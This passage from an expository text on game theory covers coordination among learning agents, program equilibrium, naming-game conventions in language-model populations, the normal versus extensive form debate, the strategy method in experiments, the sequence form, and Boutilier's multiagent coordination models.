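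Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003), in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, avoid most of these difficulties by returning to a shared procedure. Their agents know that they have a common interest, run the same deterministic learning algorithm and list the joint actions in the same order. Each agent calculates what a single controller of both agents would do next and carries out its own part. Because both receive the same payoff, they update their records identically and keep choosing the same joint action, even though neither sees the other's action.

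In the climbing game with fixed payoffs, the agents could try all nine cells once and then play (a, a) forever. They would lose a total of 31 during the trials, but after 24 further rounds they would be ahead of agents who had played (b, b) from the start. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that their general method gets close to the best achievable average payoff in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. If the agents do not agree on who is agent 1 and who is agent 2, they can each guess an order at random, repeat this many times, and keep the guess that gave the best results.

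This strong result also holds for games with many states. But the agents share an algorithm as well as a table, which amounts to an agreement their designers made in advance.

### Programs that can read each other

Everything so far concerns agents that choose without any information about each other's present choice. Software can break this assumption in a way that people cannot, because a program is a text that another program can take as input. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in *Program equilibrium* (2004). In his model the designers play a one-shot game in which each strategy is a program:

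1. Each designer submits a program without seeing the other's.
2. A computer runs both programs and gives each of them the text of both.
3. Each program returns an action, and the original payoff table determines the payoffs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, consider a program called Match. If the other program's text is identical to its own, Match cooperates. Otherwise it defects. Here is the new game with three programs to choose from:

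| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Match** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both designers submit Match, the texts are identical and both designers get 3. A designer who switches to any other program, whether or not it is in the table, makes the opponent's program defect and can then get at most 1. (Match, Match) is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

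Defection still strictly dominates cooperation in the original table, but the designers now choose programs rather than actions from that table. Although they choose independently, the resulting actions depend on each other. A company that replaces the cooperative program with one that defects therefore also changes the other company's action, which it could not do when the two companies wrote their programs separately.

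Tennenholtz's general theorem resembles a classic result about repeated games. If the agents could obtain certain payoffs with some choice of pure or mixed strategies, and those payoffs give each agent at least what it can guarantee itself, then some pair of programs yields them in equilibrium. The agents play only once, so the threat that supports the agreement is written into the programs instead of depending on later rounds.

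Two designers who both want to cooperate may write versions of Match that differ by a space or a variable name, and both programs will then defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) offers a program that does not require identical texts. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. Two such programs may simulate each other many times over, but with probability 1 some simulation eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every level above it copies that choice. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below ½.

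Neither program removes the problem of choosing among equilibria. If both designers submit "always defect", neither gains by switching alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Match weakly dominates "always defect" in the three-program table, but this gives a designer some reason to prefer it only if she thinks the other might submit exactly the same text. The model also needs a guarantee that the displayed program is the one that will run. Rosenschein and Genesereth's arbiter provided the same kind of guarantee for promises.

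### Conventions among language models

Language-model agents usually cannot inspect each other's weights, and their designers seldom give them an agreed order of actions. But they share a lot of training data, which might help them coordinate. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), with four models released in 2023 and 2024: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

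The experimenters used a naming game, which is the drivers' game with more than two options. The basic design had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, the experimenters paired two agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten. Both agents gained points if the names matched and lost points if they differed, and each then saw the other's pick. An agent had access to only its last five encounters and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. Two agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. Yet almost all the agents in a group came to use the same name without any central direction, even in groups of up to 200.

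The payoffs treat all names alike, so the table gives no basis for predicting which name will win. In the experiments, some names won far more often than others, partly because individual models preferred certain names. But a group could also lean strongly towards one name even when single agents with no memory showed no preference. The bias then arose from how the agents reacted to their first successes and failures, so testing one agent in one game would not have revealed it.

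They also added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of these, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed depended on the model and on the name. Such conventions are equilibria because no ordinary agent gains by deviating alone, but a small group that deviates regardless of gain can still overturn them.

Coordination is harder when agents prefer different conventions. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play a game in which two agents want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 did poorly with a simple partner that alternated, because it kept choosing its own favourite. It could recognise the alternation when asked to predict the partner's next move, and it coordinated better when it had to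 make that prediction before choosing. Its failure was therefore at least partly a failure to use what it could predict, which no payoff table would show.

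## A market-entry game turned into one table

In many encounters, one agent acts first and another sees the action before it replies. Such an encounter can still become a one-shot game if each agent chooses a complete plan before the encounter begins. Game theorists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this conversion loses anything that matters. A small market-entry game shows what they disagree about.

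One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. Another firm, the entrant, can stay out or enter. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates the newcomer or fights a price war. The entrant's payoff comes first:

```
              Entrant
             /       \
       stay out      enter
          /             \
        0, 2          Incumbent
                      /       \
             accommodate      fight
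                   /             \
                 1, 1          −1, −1
```

The entrant has two strategies, to stay out and to enter. The incumbent also has two, but each is a conditional instruction: accommodate if the entrant enters, or fight if the entrant enters. The table of complete plans is:

| | Accommodate if entry | Fight if entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

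The tree has three endings but the table has four cells, because the ending in which the entrant stays out appears twice. Larger trees produce more repetition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown convert a tree with five endings into a table of 16 cells, where one ending fills four cells.

(Enter, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would get −1 instead of 1 by fighting. (Stay out, Fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant would get −1 instead of 0 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate. Staying out can be a best response even if the incumbent is not certain to fight. If the incumbent fights with probability q, entry yields 1 − 2q on average, which is no better than staying out when q is at least ½.

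### Why choosing in advance seems to lose nothing

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended this kind of conversion by arguing that an agent can decide in advance how it would respond to anything it might learn during the game. A referee could then carry out the agents' plans, and the game would end just as if they had played it themselves. Since each agent picks its plan without seeing the other's, the choice of plans is a one-shot game.

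The argument assumes that thinking through every contingency takes no time or computation, and that the agent will still follow its plan when the time comes to act.

### A threat the incumbent would not carry out

Once the entrant has entered, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it accommodates. Its plan to fight leaves its payoff unchanged only if the entrant stays out. An entrant that foresees the accommodation will enter despite the threat. Reinhard Selten objected in 1965 that the table has an equilibrium that depends on a threat the incumbent has no reason to carry out.

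His remedy was to test the agents' strategies at every point of the tree, including points that play never reaches. A subgame consists of one position and everything that follows it, as long as no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision is a subgame with one agent. Its only equilibrium is to accommodate, which rules out (Stay out, Fight).

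In a tree with perfect information, backward induction finds such an equilibrium:

1. At each last decision, find the action that is best for the agent who moves there.
2. Replace that decision with the payoffs that follow from the action.
3. Repeat until only the first decision is left.

Here backward induction replaces the incumbent's decision with its payoffs, (1, 1), so the entrant prefers entering, which yields 1, to staying out, which yields 0. The 1 is a continuation value, the entrant's payoff from the rest of the game. By using such values, backward induction also divides a long encounter into small problems. It visits each position once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

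Selten's objection applies only if the incumbent can change its mind. If the incumbent installs a program that controls its prices, cannot alter it afterwards, and shows it to the entrant before the entrant decides, then the incumbent moves first in the game tree. It earns 2 if the program is set to fight, because the entrant stays out, and 1 if the program is set to accommodate, because the entrant comes in. The threat to fight is now credible, so the incumbent should make it.

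If instead both firms submit binding programs without seeing each other's, the two-by-two table describes their situation exactly. A program written to fight entry will do so even if its owner would by then prefer to accommodate. But the incumbent still has no reason to submit that program, since it does no better than the accommodating one if the entrant stays out and worse if the entrant comes in.

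### Trouble with longer trees

Backward induction requires few assumptions about the agents in the entry game. The incumbent must prefer 1 to −1, and the entrant must know that. In longer trees, agents must keep believing that the others are rational even after seeing moves that contradict this.

The standard example is the centipede game. Two agents take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version there are five decisions:

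| Who moves | Payoffs if this agent stops |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1, 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0, 2 |
| Agent 1 | 3, 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2, 4 |
| Agent 1 | 4, 3 |

If nobody stops, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 5. At the last decision, agent 1 stops because it prefers 4 to 3. Agent 2 expects this and stops one step earlier, because it also prefers 4 to 3. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, so agent 1 stops at once and gets 1, although both agents would do better at any of the last three endings. In laboratory experiments, people usually keep passing until the game is nearly over.

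Backward induction also has a theoretical problem. If agent 1 passes at the first decision, it has done something a backward inducer would never do, and agent 2 must decide what to expect from it next. Agent 2 should stop if it still expects agent 1 to reason by backward induction from then on, but passing may be better if it concludes that agent 1 reasons differently. *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) responds to this problem by weakening the requirement of rational play at positions that agents reach only by violating it. The weaker notion is close to one that Selten defined for the table in 1975, so doubts about backward induction can lead back towards the normal form.

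*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes an incumbent that faces a different potential entrant in each of 20 towns, one after another. In the last town the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates, and backward induction extends this to all 20 towns. Selten still found it more convincing to fight early entrants to discourage later ones, and said he would do so in the incumbent's place. Treating the 20 encounters as separate one-shot games gives the same answer as backward induction, and rules out the reputation that made fighting attractive to him.

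### The case for the table

Many theorists accept that the incumbent's threat is not credible but think the table is enough to show it, without the tree. The incumbent's payoffs in the two columns are equal when the entrant stays out, and accommodating gives it a higher payoff when the entrant enters, so accommodating weakly dominates fighting. Once fighting is eliminated, the entrant's best choice is to enter. If the entrant sometimes enters by mistake, with probability ε, a plan to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2ε, which rules out fighting for any positive ε.

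Longer games require deleting weakly dominated strategies repeatedly, and the order of deletion can then affect the result. *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game* shows that when repeated deletion solves a game, the calculation is equivalent to backward induction in some tree. The tree supplies an order of deletion that the table lacks. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, define a version of weak dominance for trees. They prove that if the tree is finite and the agents never forget what they knew or did, common reasoning about this version leaves the same strategies as common reasoning about weak dominance in the table.

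A more general argument for the table starts from the fact that several different trees can represent the same situation. In 1952, F. B. Thompson listed four ways to redraw a tree without changing anything strategic. One swaps the order of two moves when neither agent sees the other's, as in matching pennies. Another merges two successive decisions by the same agent. The reduced normal form is the table after merging all strategies that give every agent the same payoffs whatever the others do. Thompson's operations turn one tree into another exactly when the two trees have the same reduced normal form.

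Solution concepts based on the tree can give different answers for such trees. To see how, let the entrant choose between a large plant and a small one. The incumbent sees that the entrant has come in, but not the size of the plant:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter with large plant** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Enter with small plant** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

The entrant does better with the large plant in both columns. The incumbent prefers to fight a small entrant but not a large one.

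Suppose first that the entrant makes a single three-way choice. The incumbent's information set then contains two positions, so no subgame begins there, and subgame perfection does not exclude (Stay out, Fight). *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives a stronger test for such cases. Each agent must have beliefs about how play reached each of its information sets, even those it never expects to reach, and must act optimally from there on given those beliefs. The threat to fight also passes this test. An incumbent that did not expect entry may believe that the entrant has a small plant with probability p. Fighting then yields 2p − 1 and accommodating yields 1 − p, so fighting is at least as good whenever p is ⅔ or more.

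If the entrant instead decides first whether to enter and then which plant to build, it will certainly build the large one once it has entered. Kreps and Wilson's test now requires the incumbent to believe this, so the incumbent accommodates and the entrant enters. Splitting the decision in two removes an equilibrium, although the reduced table is unchanged.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, thought that a rational solution should be invariant to such redrawing and should also satisfy backward induction and iterated dominance. They looked for sets of equilibria, rather than single equilibria, that meet these conditions. In the table with the two plants, iterated dominance is enough to show that the entrant enters. The large plant strictly dominates the small one, and once the small plant is eliminated, accommodating weakly dominates fighting.

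Eric van Damme had linked the table to the tree in another way in 1984, using Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, in which agents make more harmful mistakes far less often than less harmful ones. An entrant that means to stay out loses more by building the small plant than the large one, so a surprise entrant almost always has a large plant, and the incumbent should accommodate. Van Damme proved that every proper equilibrium of a table gives an equilibrium that passes Kreps and Wilson's test in every tree with that table.

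The table even retains parts of the tree. The incumbent's two columns in the original game differ only in the row where the entrant enters, so the incumbent can choose between them as if entry had happened, without affecting its payoff in any other case. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, call this property strategic independence and use it to define subgames and information sets in the reduced table. They use these to construct counterparts of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium that don't refer to a tree.

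*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) continues this programme. It combines a backward-induction requirement with two invariance requirements, that the solution should not change when irrelevant strategies are added or when irrelevant players are added. For almost all game trees, any solution concept that meets these requirements must choose among the outcomes selected by a later version of Kohlberg and Mertens's stability.

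### The case for the tree

A defender of Kreps and Wilson can reply that the two trees with the plants are different situations. If the entrant made one three-way choice, its unexpected entry might be a slip, and nothing in the game shows which plant it would have slipped into choosing. If it chose the plant separately, it did so after the unexpected entry, presumably with some care. The disagreement is then about how to explain an unexpected move. Someone who explains it as a mistake needs to know at which points the agent could have made one, and redrawing the tree changes those points. They matter less to someone who wants a theory of agents that never make mistakes.

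Payoffs can be equal by coincidence or because they belong to the same ending. The top row of the entry table has two cells with 0, 2. In the tree these cells are one event, so their payoffs must be equal. But the same numbers could describe an incumbent that chooses between two plans at the same time as the entrant, with two separate outcomes that happen to pay equally. In that game, if the incumbent's payoff at (Stay out, Fight) rises from 2 to 2.01, perhaps because lenders like a tough firm, fighting is no longer weakly dominated, and (Stay out, Fight) becomes an equilibrium in which each firm would lose by deviating. Payoffs estimated from noisy data will rarely be exactly equal in two cells, so anyone relying on them may miss a tie that the tree would have revealed.

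Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, keep the endings apart by writing their names in the table in place of payoffs. Their example is a centipede with three decisions, in which agent 1 moves first and last:

| | Agent 2 stops | Agent 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stops at once** | ending 1 | ending 1 |
| **Agent 1 passes, then stops** | ending 2 | ending 3 |
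| **Agent 1 passes twice** | ending 2 | ending 4 |

Agent 1 has four complete plans, but two of them end the game immediately and differ only in what the agent would do if it continued, so the reduced table merges them. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that no tree has exactly this table as its full normal form. With three strategies for agent 1 and two for agent 2, each agent can have only one decision point. If agent 1 moved first, two of its actions would have to end the game regardless of agent 2, but the table has only one such row. If agent 2 moved first, one column would have to contain a single ending, and neither does. Recovering the original tree therefore requires a record of which strategies were merged.

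The reduced table is still enough to find an equilibrium that satisfies backward induction, so this does not refute van Damme's theorem. But someone building the agents also needs to know who acts when and on what information, and the reduced table alone may not contain that.

### How people play a tree and its table

In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether real people would play two game trees with the same payoff table in measurably different ways. Rapoport's *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (1997) reports that they do, based on experiments with public goods, shared resources and pure coordination.

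Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson ran the experiment closest to the entry game, reported in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects* (1994). They gave people the same two-person games as trees and as tables. With the table, people were much more likely to make threats they would have no reason to carry out, and to fear such threats from others. The difference was greatest in the simplest game, where the equivalence of the two forms should be easiest to see, and it shrank or disappeared in three-stage games.

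Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation of games*, also found systematic differences between how people played small games shown as trees and as tables. First movers chose the option that gave the other person a move somewhat more often when they saw the tree, while second movers behaved the same in both forms. Some people may like to give others a say, and a tree makes it more obvious that they can.

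A larger group of experiments keeps the order of moves but changes when people commit to their choices. In the direct-response method, a person sees what the other has done and then replies. In the strategy method, the person states in advance a reply to every possible action, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined. Experimenters like the strategy method because it gives data on rare events. In one game by Charness and Rabin, only five of 66 first movers let the other person choose, so direct response would have produced five replies instead of 66.

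Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. This is fairly encouraging for the referee argument, but small experiments can miss a real difference, and the studies used very different games. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which people had to state at most two conditional choices, so the survey does not support the idea that asking for more conditional choices makes the strategy method less reliable.

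Punishment, which is what the incumbent threatens, is the main exception. In all five relevant studies, people punished more when they replied directly. The starkest result comes from a game that Brosig and colleagues ran in 2003. After a selfish move, the responder could take 7 and leave the first mover with 10, or give up 2 of the 7 to reduce the first mover's payoff to −4. Of the responders who had just seen the selfish move, 42% punished it, compared with none of those who planned their reply in advance. When punishing cost 7 instead of 2, the two methods gave similar results, perhaps because few people were willing to pay that much.

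This need not conflict with the finding of Schotter and colleagues that subjects threatened more when they chose whole plans from a table, since the experiments changed different things. A table hides the moment when a player must carry out a threat and take the loss, so the threat looks harmless to the player making it. The strategy method leaves that moment visible but removes the provocation. A real incumbent might make an empty threat on paper and then fight out of anger once the entrant has arrived.

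People can also relent instead of carrying out a punishment they had planned. In another experiment that Brandts and Charness describe, Offerman and colleagues recommended cooperating until someone defects and then punishing. Eight of 30 actual choices differed from the strategy that the same person had submitted, typically because the person cooperated when the strategy called for defection. Without the recommendation, three of 31 differed.

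If the incumbent can get angry, it matters whether the numbers in the tree stand for money or utility. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that the two methods are equivalent when the payoffs are money, but not necessarily in the game people actually play, where the payoffs are their utilities. If fighting an intruder gives the incumbent satisfaction worth more than 2, then fighting is worth more than 1 in total, and its threat is credible after all.

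Players with limited reasoning can also behave differently in the two forms. In a model by Lin and Palfrey, which Battigalli discusses in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* (2024), the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others respond to less sophisticated players. In the five-move centipede, agent 1 has three chances to stop. If it decides move by move, tossing a coin each time, it stops at the first chance with probability ½. If it instead picks a plan in advance, choosing at random among "stop at the first, second or third chance, or never", that probability is ¼. A slightly more sophisticated opponent therefore faces different odds in the two versions. Experiments on the centipede suggest that people also behave differently when they choose a stopping point in advance.

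### A million plans for a small tree

Even where the table is correct, it may be far too large to write down. Suppose chance picks one of 20 markets, both firms see which one, and they play the entry game there with payoffs specific to that market. The tree has only 60 endings, but the incumbent has 20 information sets with two actions at each, which gives it 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strategies. The entrant has just as many, so the table has about 1.1 trillion cells.

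The reduced normal form sometimes makes the table smaller. An agent with 20 successive chances to stop a centipede game also has 1,048,576 strategies, but only 21 of them differ in effect, because what it would do after stopping is irrelevant. The table for the 20 markets doesn't shrink, because any two plans for the incumbent differ in at least one market that chance might pick.

Backward induction solves the same tree with 40 comparisons, two for each market. It works because nothing links the markets, so the encounter splits into 20 small games. It also needs perfect information. When an agent cannot tell which of several positions it is at, its best action depends on how likely each position is. Those probabilities depend on the agents' earlier actions, which an analyst working backwards has not yet determined.

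### The sequence form

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel dealt with such trees in *Fast Algorithms for Finding Randomized Strategies in Game Trees* (1994) by replacing complete plans, which cover every contingency, with sequences. A sequence lists an agent's own actions along a single path from the start of the tree to some position.

Take the tree in which the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses a plant. The entrant has five sequences, including the empty one in which it has not yet acted. The incumbent has three. Each ending belongs to one pair of sequences:

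| | No action yet | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No action yet** | | | |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | | |
| **Enter** | | | |
| **Enter, large** | | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Enter, small** | | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

Every ending now appears exactly once, and the blank cells count as zero. An agent does not pick a single row here, as it would in an ordinary payoff table. It gives each sequence a weight w, which is the probability that the agent plays all the actions in the sequence if the other agent and chance allow it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each decision, the weights of the continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there:

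w(stay out) + w(enter) = 1

w(enter, large) + w(enter, small) = w(enter)

Suppose that the entrant enters with probability 0.8 and, having entered, builds the large plant with probability 0.75. The weights are 0.2 for staying out, 0.8 for entering, 0.6 for entering with the large plant and 0.2 for entering with the small one. One can recover the probability of the large plant by division, since 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the incumbent fights half the time, the entrant's expected payoff is

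0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.2.

The method doesn't make this game smaller, because the entrant has five sequences and only four plans. But an agent with k information sets and two actions at each has 2k + 1 sequences and 2ᵏ plans. For k = 20, that is 41 sequences instead of 1,048,576 plans. The sequence count assumes that the agent remembers its earlier actions and what it knew, so that only one sequence leads to each information set.

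The weights also make the calculation easier. The probability of a path is a product of the probabilities along it, such as 0.8 × 0.75, and products are awkward to optimise. With weights, an agent's expected payoff is a weighted sum as long as the other agent's weights stay fixed, so finding a best response is a linear program, a standard problem with linear constraints that computers solve quickly. In a zero-sum game between two agents, one linear program finds an equilibrium, and its size grows in proportion to the tree. In other two-agent games, equilibria are harder to find and the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case, but the description they start from is still about as small as the tree.

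The sequence form, like the ordinary table, allows a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. Ruling out threats that are not credible takes a further requirement, for example that every sequence has at least a tiny weight, so that the incumbent cannot ignore the possibility of entry.

The tree itself can also be too large to search in full. Shoham and Leyton-Brown put the tree for chess at around 10¹⁵⁰ positions. In a zero-sum game with perfect information, a program can skip a branch once it knows that one of the players has a better alternative earlier in the tree. At best, this reduces the work for a search m moves deep, with b options at each move, from about bᵐ to about b^(m/2), which is still far too much for a whole game of chess. Chess programs therefore stop the search at some depth and use an evaluation function, which estimates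 the value of a position from features such as the remaining pieces. Backward induction then treats these estimates as real payoffs, so a misjudged position at the cut-off can determine the first move.

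## Two robots and one game for each state

We can divide an encounter with no fixed end into small tables, one for each state, by using one number to stand for everything that could still happen. A chess program also uses a number this way when it stops its search early. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) divided encounters like this for teams whose members all receive the same payoff. Vidal's claim should suit such teams best, but the numbers in the tables can still be wrong because they depend on how well the agents will coordinate later.

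### From one controller to separate robots

Boutilier's model is the multiagent Markov decision process, or MMDP, a Markov game in which every agent has the same payoff function r(x, a). All the agents see the current state x and know the rules. (Teams whose members see different things need another model.)

Because the payoff is shared, one can first imagine a single controller that picks the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The optimal value function V*(x) is the highest discounted total that this controller can expect from state x onward. It satisfies

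V*(x) = max over a of Q*(x, a), where

Q*(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V*(x′).

The standard way to solve these equations is value iteration. It starts with a guess for every state, such as zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guesses. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 that error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 passes.

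A controller that always picks a joint action with the highest Q* does as well as possible, and it needs only the current state to do so. For two robots with two actions each and 20 states, a table of complete policies would be as large as the table for the 20 markets, but the Q*-values fit into 20 tables of four cells each.

Real robots have no controller. Each can calculate Q* for itself and get the same numbers as its partner, but then it has to choose its own part of the joint action. Boutilier calls an agent's action potentially individually optimal in state x if it belongs to at least one joint action with the highest Q*(x, a). The state game for x contains only these actions, with their Q*-values as payoffs. In Boutilier's example, two agents must both go left or both go right:

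| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 |

Left and right are both potentially individually optimal for each agent, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. This difficulty arises only if at least two agents have more than one such action. The climbing game avoids it because (a, a) is the only best outcome. Agents that know the table and trust each other to aim for the best outcome will both play a, although many learners that had to discover the payoffs failed at the same game.

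In the penalty game, the construction keeps a and c for each agent and discards b. If the penalty is −10 and each agent tosses a coin to choose between a and c, they average 0, whereas (b, b) would give them 2. Discarding b is a mistake unless the team has a reliable way to choose between the two best outcomes.

### A convention that each robot can apply alone

The most reliable way is to agree on a rule in advance. Boutilier's lexicographic convention needs an order of the agents and an order of each agent's actions:

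1. Agent 1 takes the first of its actions that belongs to an optimal joint action.
2. Agent 2 takes the first of its actions that, together with agent 1's choice, still belongs to an optimal joint action.
3. The remaining agents continue in the same way.

Every agent works through the whole list and then carries out its own part, so the agents don't need to exchange messages. If left comes before right, both robots in the example go left. The second step matters when the robots must take different doors. If each took its own first potentially optimal action, both would choose the left door. Under the convention, agent 1 goes left and agent 2, having worked this out, goes right.

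The resulting policy is optimal. Let U(x) be its value from state x, and a(x) the joint action that the convention selects there. Then U(x) = r(x, a(x)) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a(x)) U(x′). Since a(x) has the highest Q*-value in every state, V* satisfies the same equation, and for γ below 1 the equation has only one solution. So U = V*, and the continuation values in the state games are correct because the agents will coordinate in every later state.

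The robots also need the same table, including any ties. Suppose each robot has estimated the values from its own experience. One has 1.01 for both going left and 1.00 for both going right, and the other has these numbers reversed. Neither robot sees a tie, so the tie-breaking convention doesn't apply, and one goes left while the other goes right. Rounding the estimates can restore the tie, but it fails when two estimates fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

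### Learning by counting

Robots whose designers made no agreement can try to learn a convention. In Boutilier's approach, each robot uses fictitious play, keeping a separate count of its partner's choices for each state. It picks at random when two actions look equally good.

If the counts start level in the left-or-right game, both robots toss coins. Half the time they choose the same side, and each then expects the other to repeat that choice, so both stay on that side. Otherwise they choose different sides. Each again expects the other to repeat its choice, so both switch and miss each other a second time. This levels the counts, and they toss coins again. Each toss succeeds with probability ½ and each failure leads to two misses, so the robots miss twice on average. The chance that they are still uncoordinated after ten rounds is (½)⁵, or about 3%. With a cruder rule, tossing coins until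 the first match and then repeating that choice, they miss only once on average.

Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that in every finite game with identical payoffs, the proportions in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria. Agents can still fail in every round, as Vidal's two agents did even though their proportions matched the mixed equilibrium perfectly. The same can happen to the robots if robot 1 starts with counts of 1 for left and 1.5 for right and robot 2 starts with the reverse. They then switch sides in every round and never reach a tie, so they never toss a coin. The theorem does not guarantee the coin tosses that bring the robots together.

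Robots that learn state by state also have to learn to coordinate afresh in each state. With 20 such forks and level counts, they will miss 40 times on average before they coordinate everywhere. Boutilier therefore discusses structured descriptions of states, which allow agents to generalise what they have learned. For example, a pair that has learned to keep left at one fork can try keeping left at the next.

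### The price of a wrong continuation value

As Boutilier warned, the state games contain an error while the robots are still learning, because dividing the problem into states ignores the dependencies between them. The payoffs in the current state's game use V*, which assumes that the robots will coordinate in every later state. Robots that are still learning may not.

Suppose robot 1 chooses a route for both robots. The safe route is worth 6. The risky route leads to a fork, where the robots get 10 if they take the same branch and 0 if they don't. The best joint action at the fork is worth 10, so the risky route has a payoff of 10 in the state game at the start, and robot 1 chooses it.

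If the robots have one try and choose their branches by tossing coins, the risky route is really worth ½ × 10 = 5, so Robot 1 should have taken the safe route.

If they can return to the fork after every failure, with a discount of 0.9 per try, the risky route has the value V that solves

V = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V = 5 + 0.45V,

which gives V = 5 / 0.55, or about 9.1. The risky route is now the better one. The state game still overvalues it, but the error is too small to change the decision. It would change the decision if the safe route were worth 9.5, because robot 1 would turn down 9.5 for something worth 9.1.

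Cutting the encounter off after the first try leads to the opposite mistake. Anyone who does this will value the risky route at 5 and reject it for a safe route worth between 5 and 9.1, even though the risky route is better.

The overvaluation grows when there are several forks in a row. Suppose the robots must match at three forks to collect the 10, and travel between forks takes no time. With repeated tries, each unlearned fork multiplies the value of what lies beyond it by 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, so the route is worth 7.5 at the start. With a single try at each fork, it is worth 1.25. The state game gives 10 in both cases.

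### Putting coordination into the state

Three years later, Boutilier repaired the method in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) by adding the condition of the coordination mechanism to the state. A mechanism is any procedure the agents use to settle on a joint action, such as tossing coins until they match. Its condition is the part of the past that affects their next choice. This is "no match yet", "matched on left" or "matched on right" for the coin-tossing rule, and the counts for the counting rule.

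Let m be the condition. At a fork, the mechanism determines the probability σ(a | x, m) of each joint action, and the result changes m to m′. The value of the fork is then

V(x, m) = Σₐ σ(a | x, m) · [r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′, m′)].

Elsewhere the agents choose the best action as before, but with these values in place of V*. They can therefore decide whether a coordination problem is worth entering at all. For the two routes, value iteration gives the following results when the robots have tried nothing yet and may still take the safe route after a failure:

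| Tries left | Safe route | Risky route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Safe |
| 2 | 6 | 7.70 | Risky |
| 3 | 6 | 8.47 | Risky |
| 4 | 6 | 8.81 | Risky |
| No limit | 6 | 9.09 | Risky |

Having two tries left instead of one reverses the decision. The value is then 5 + 0.45 × 6, because robots that miss at the fork will take the safe route next.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, make the 1999 argument again with a harsher game that the agents play repeatedly. In each round, the first agent can opt out for a safe 6 or opt in. If it opts in, the agents get 10 for matching actions and −10 for different ones. Choosing at random after opting in earns 0 on average, which is worse than 6 in a single round, but once the agents have matched, they can repeat those actions and get 10 in every later round.

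Suppose the agents toss coins until they match, and discount each round by 0.9. A coordinated pair expects 10 / 0.1 = 100, and a pair that always opts out expects 60. For a pair that opts in without having matched yet,

V = ½ × 100 + ½ × (−10 + 0.9V) = 45 + 0.45V,

so V is about 82, and they should opt in. Repeating the calculation for other discounts shows that opting in is worthwhile only if the discount per round is above 0.75. At 0.5, for instance, it is worth 6.7 and opting out is worth 12.

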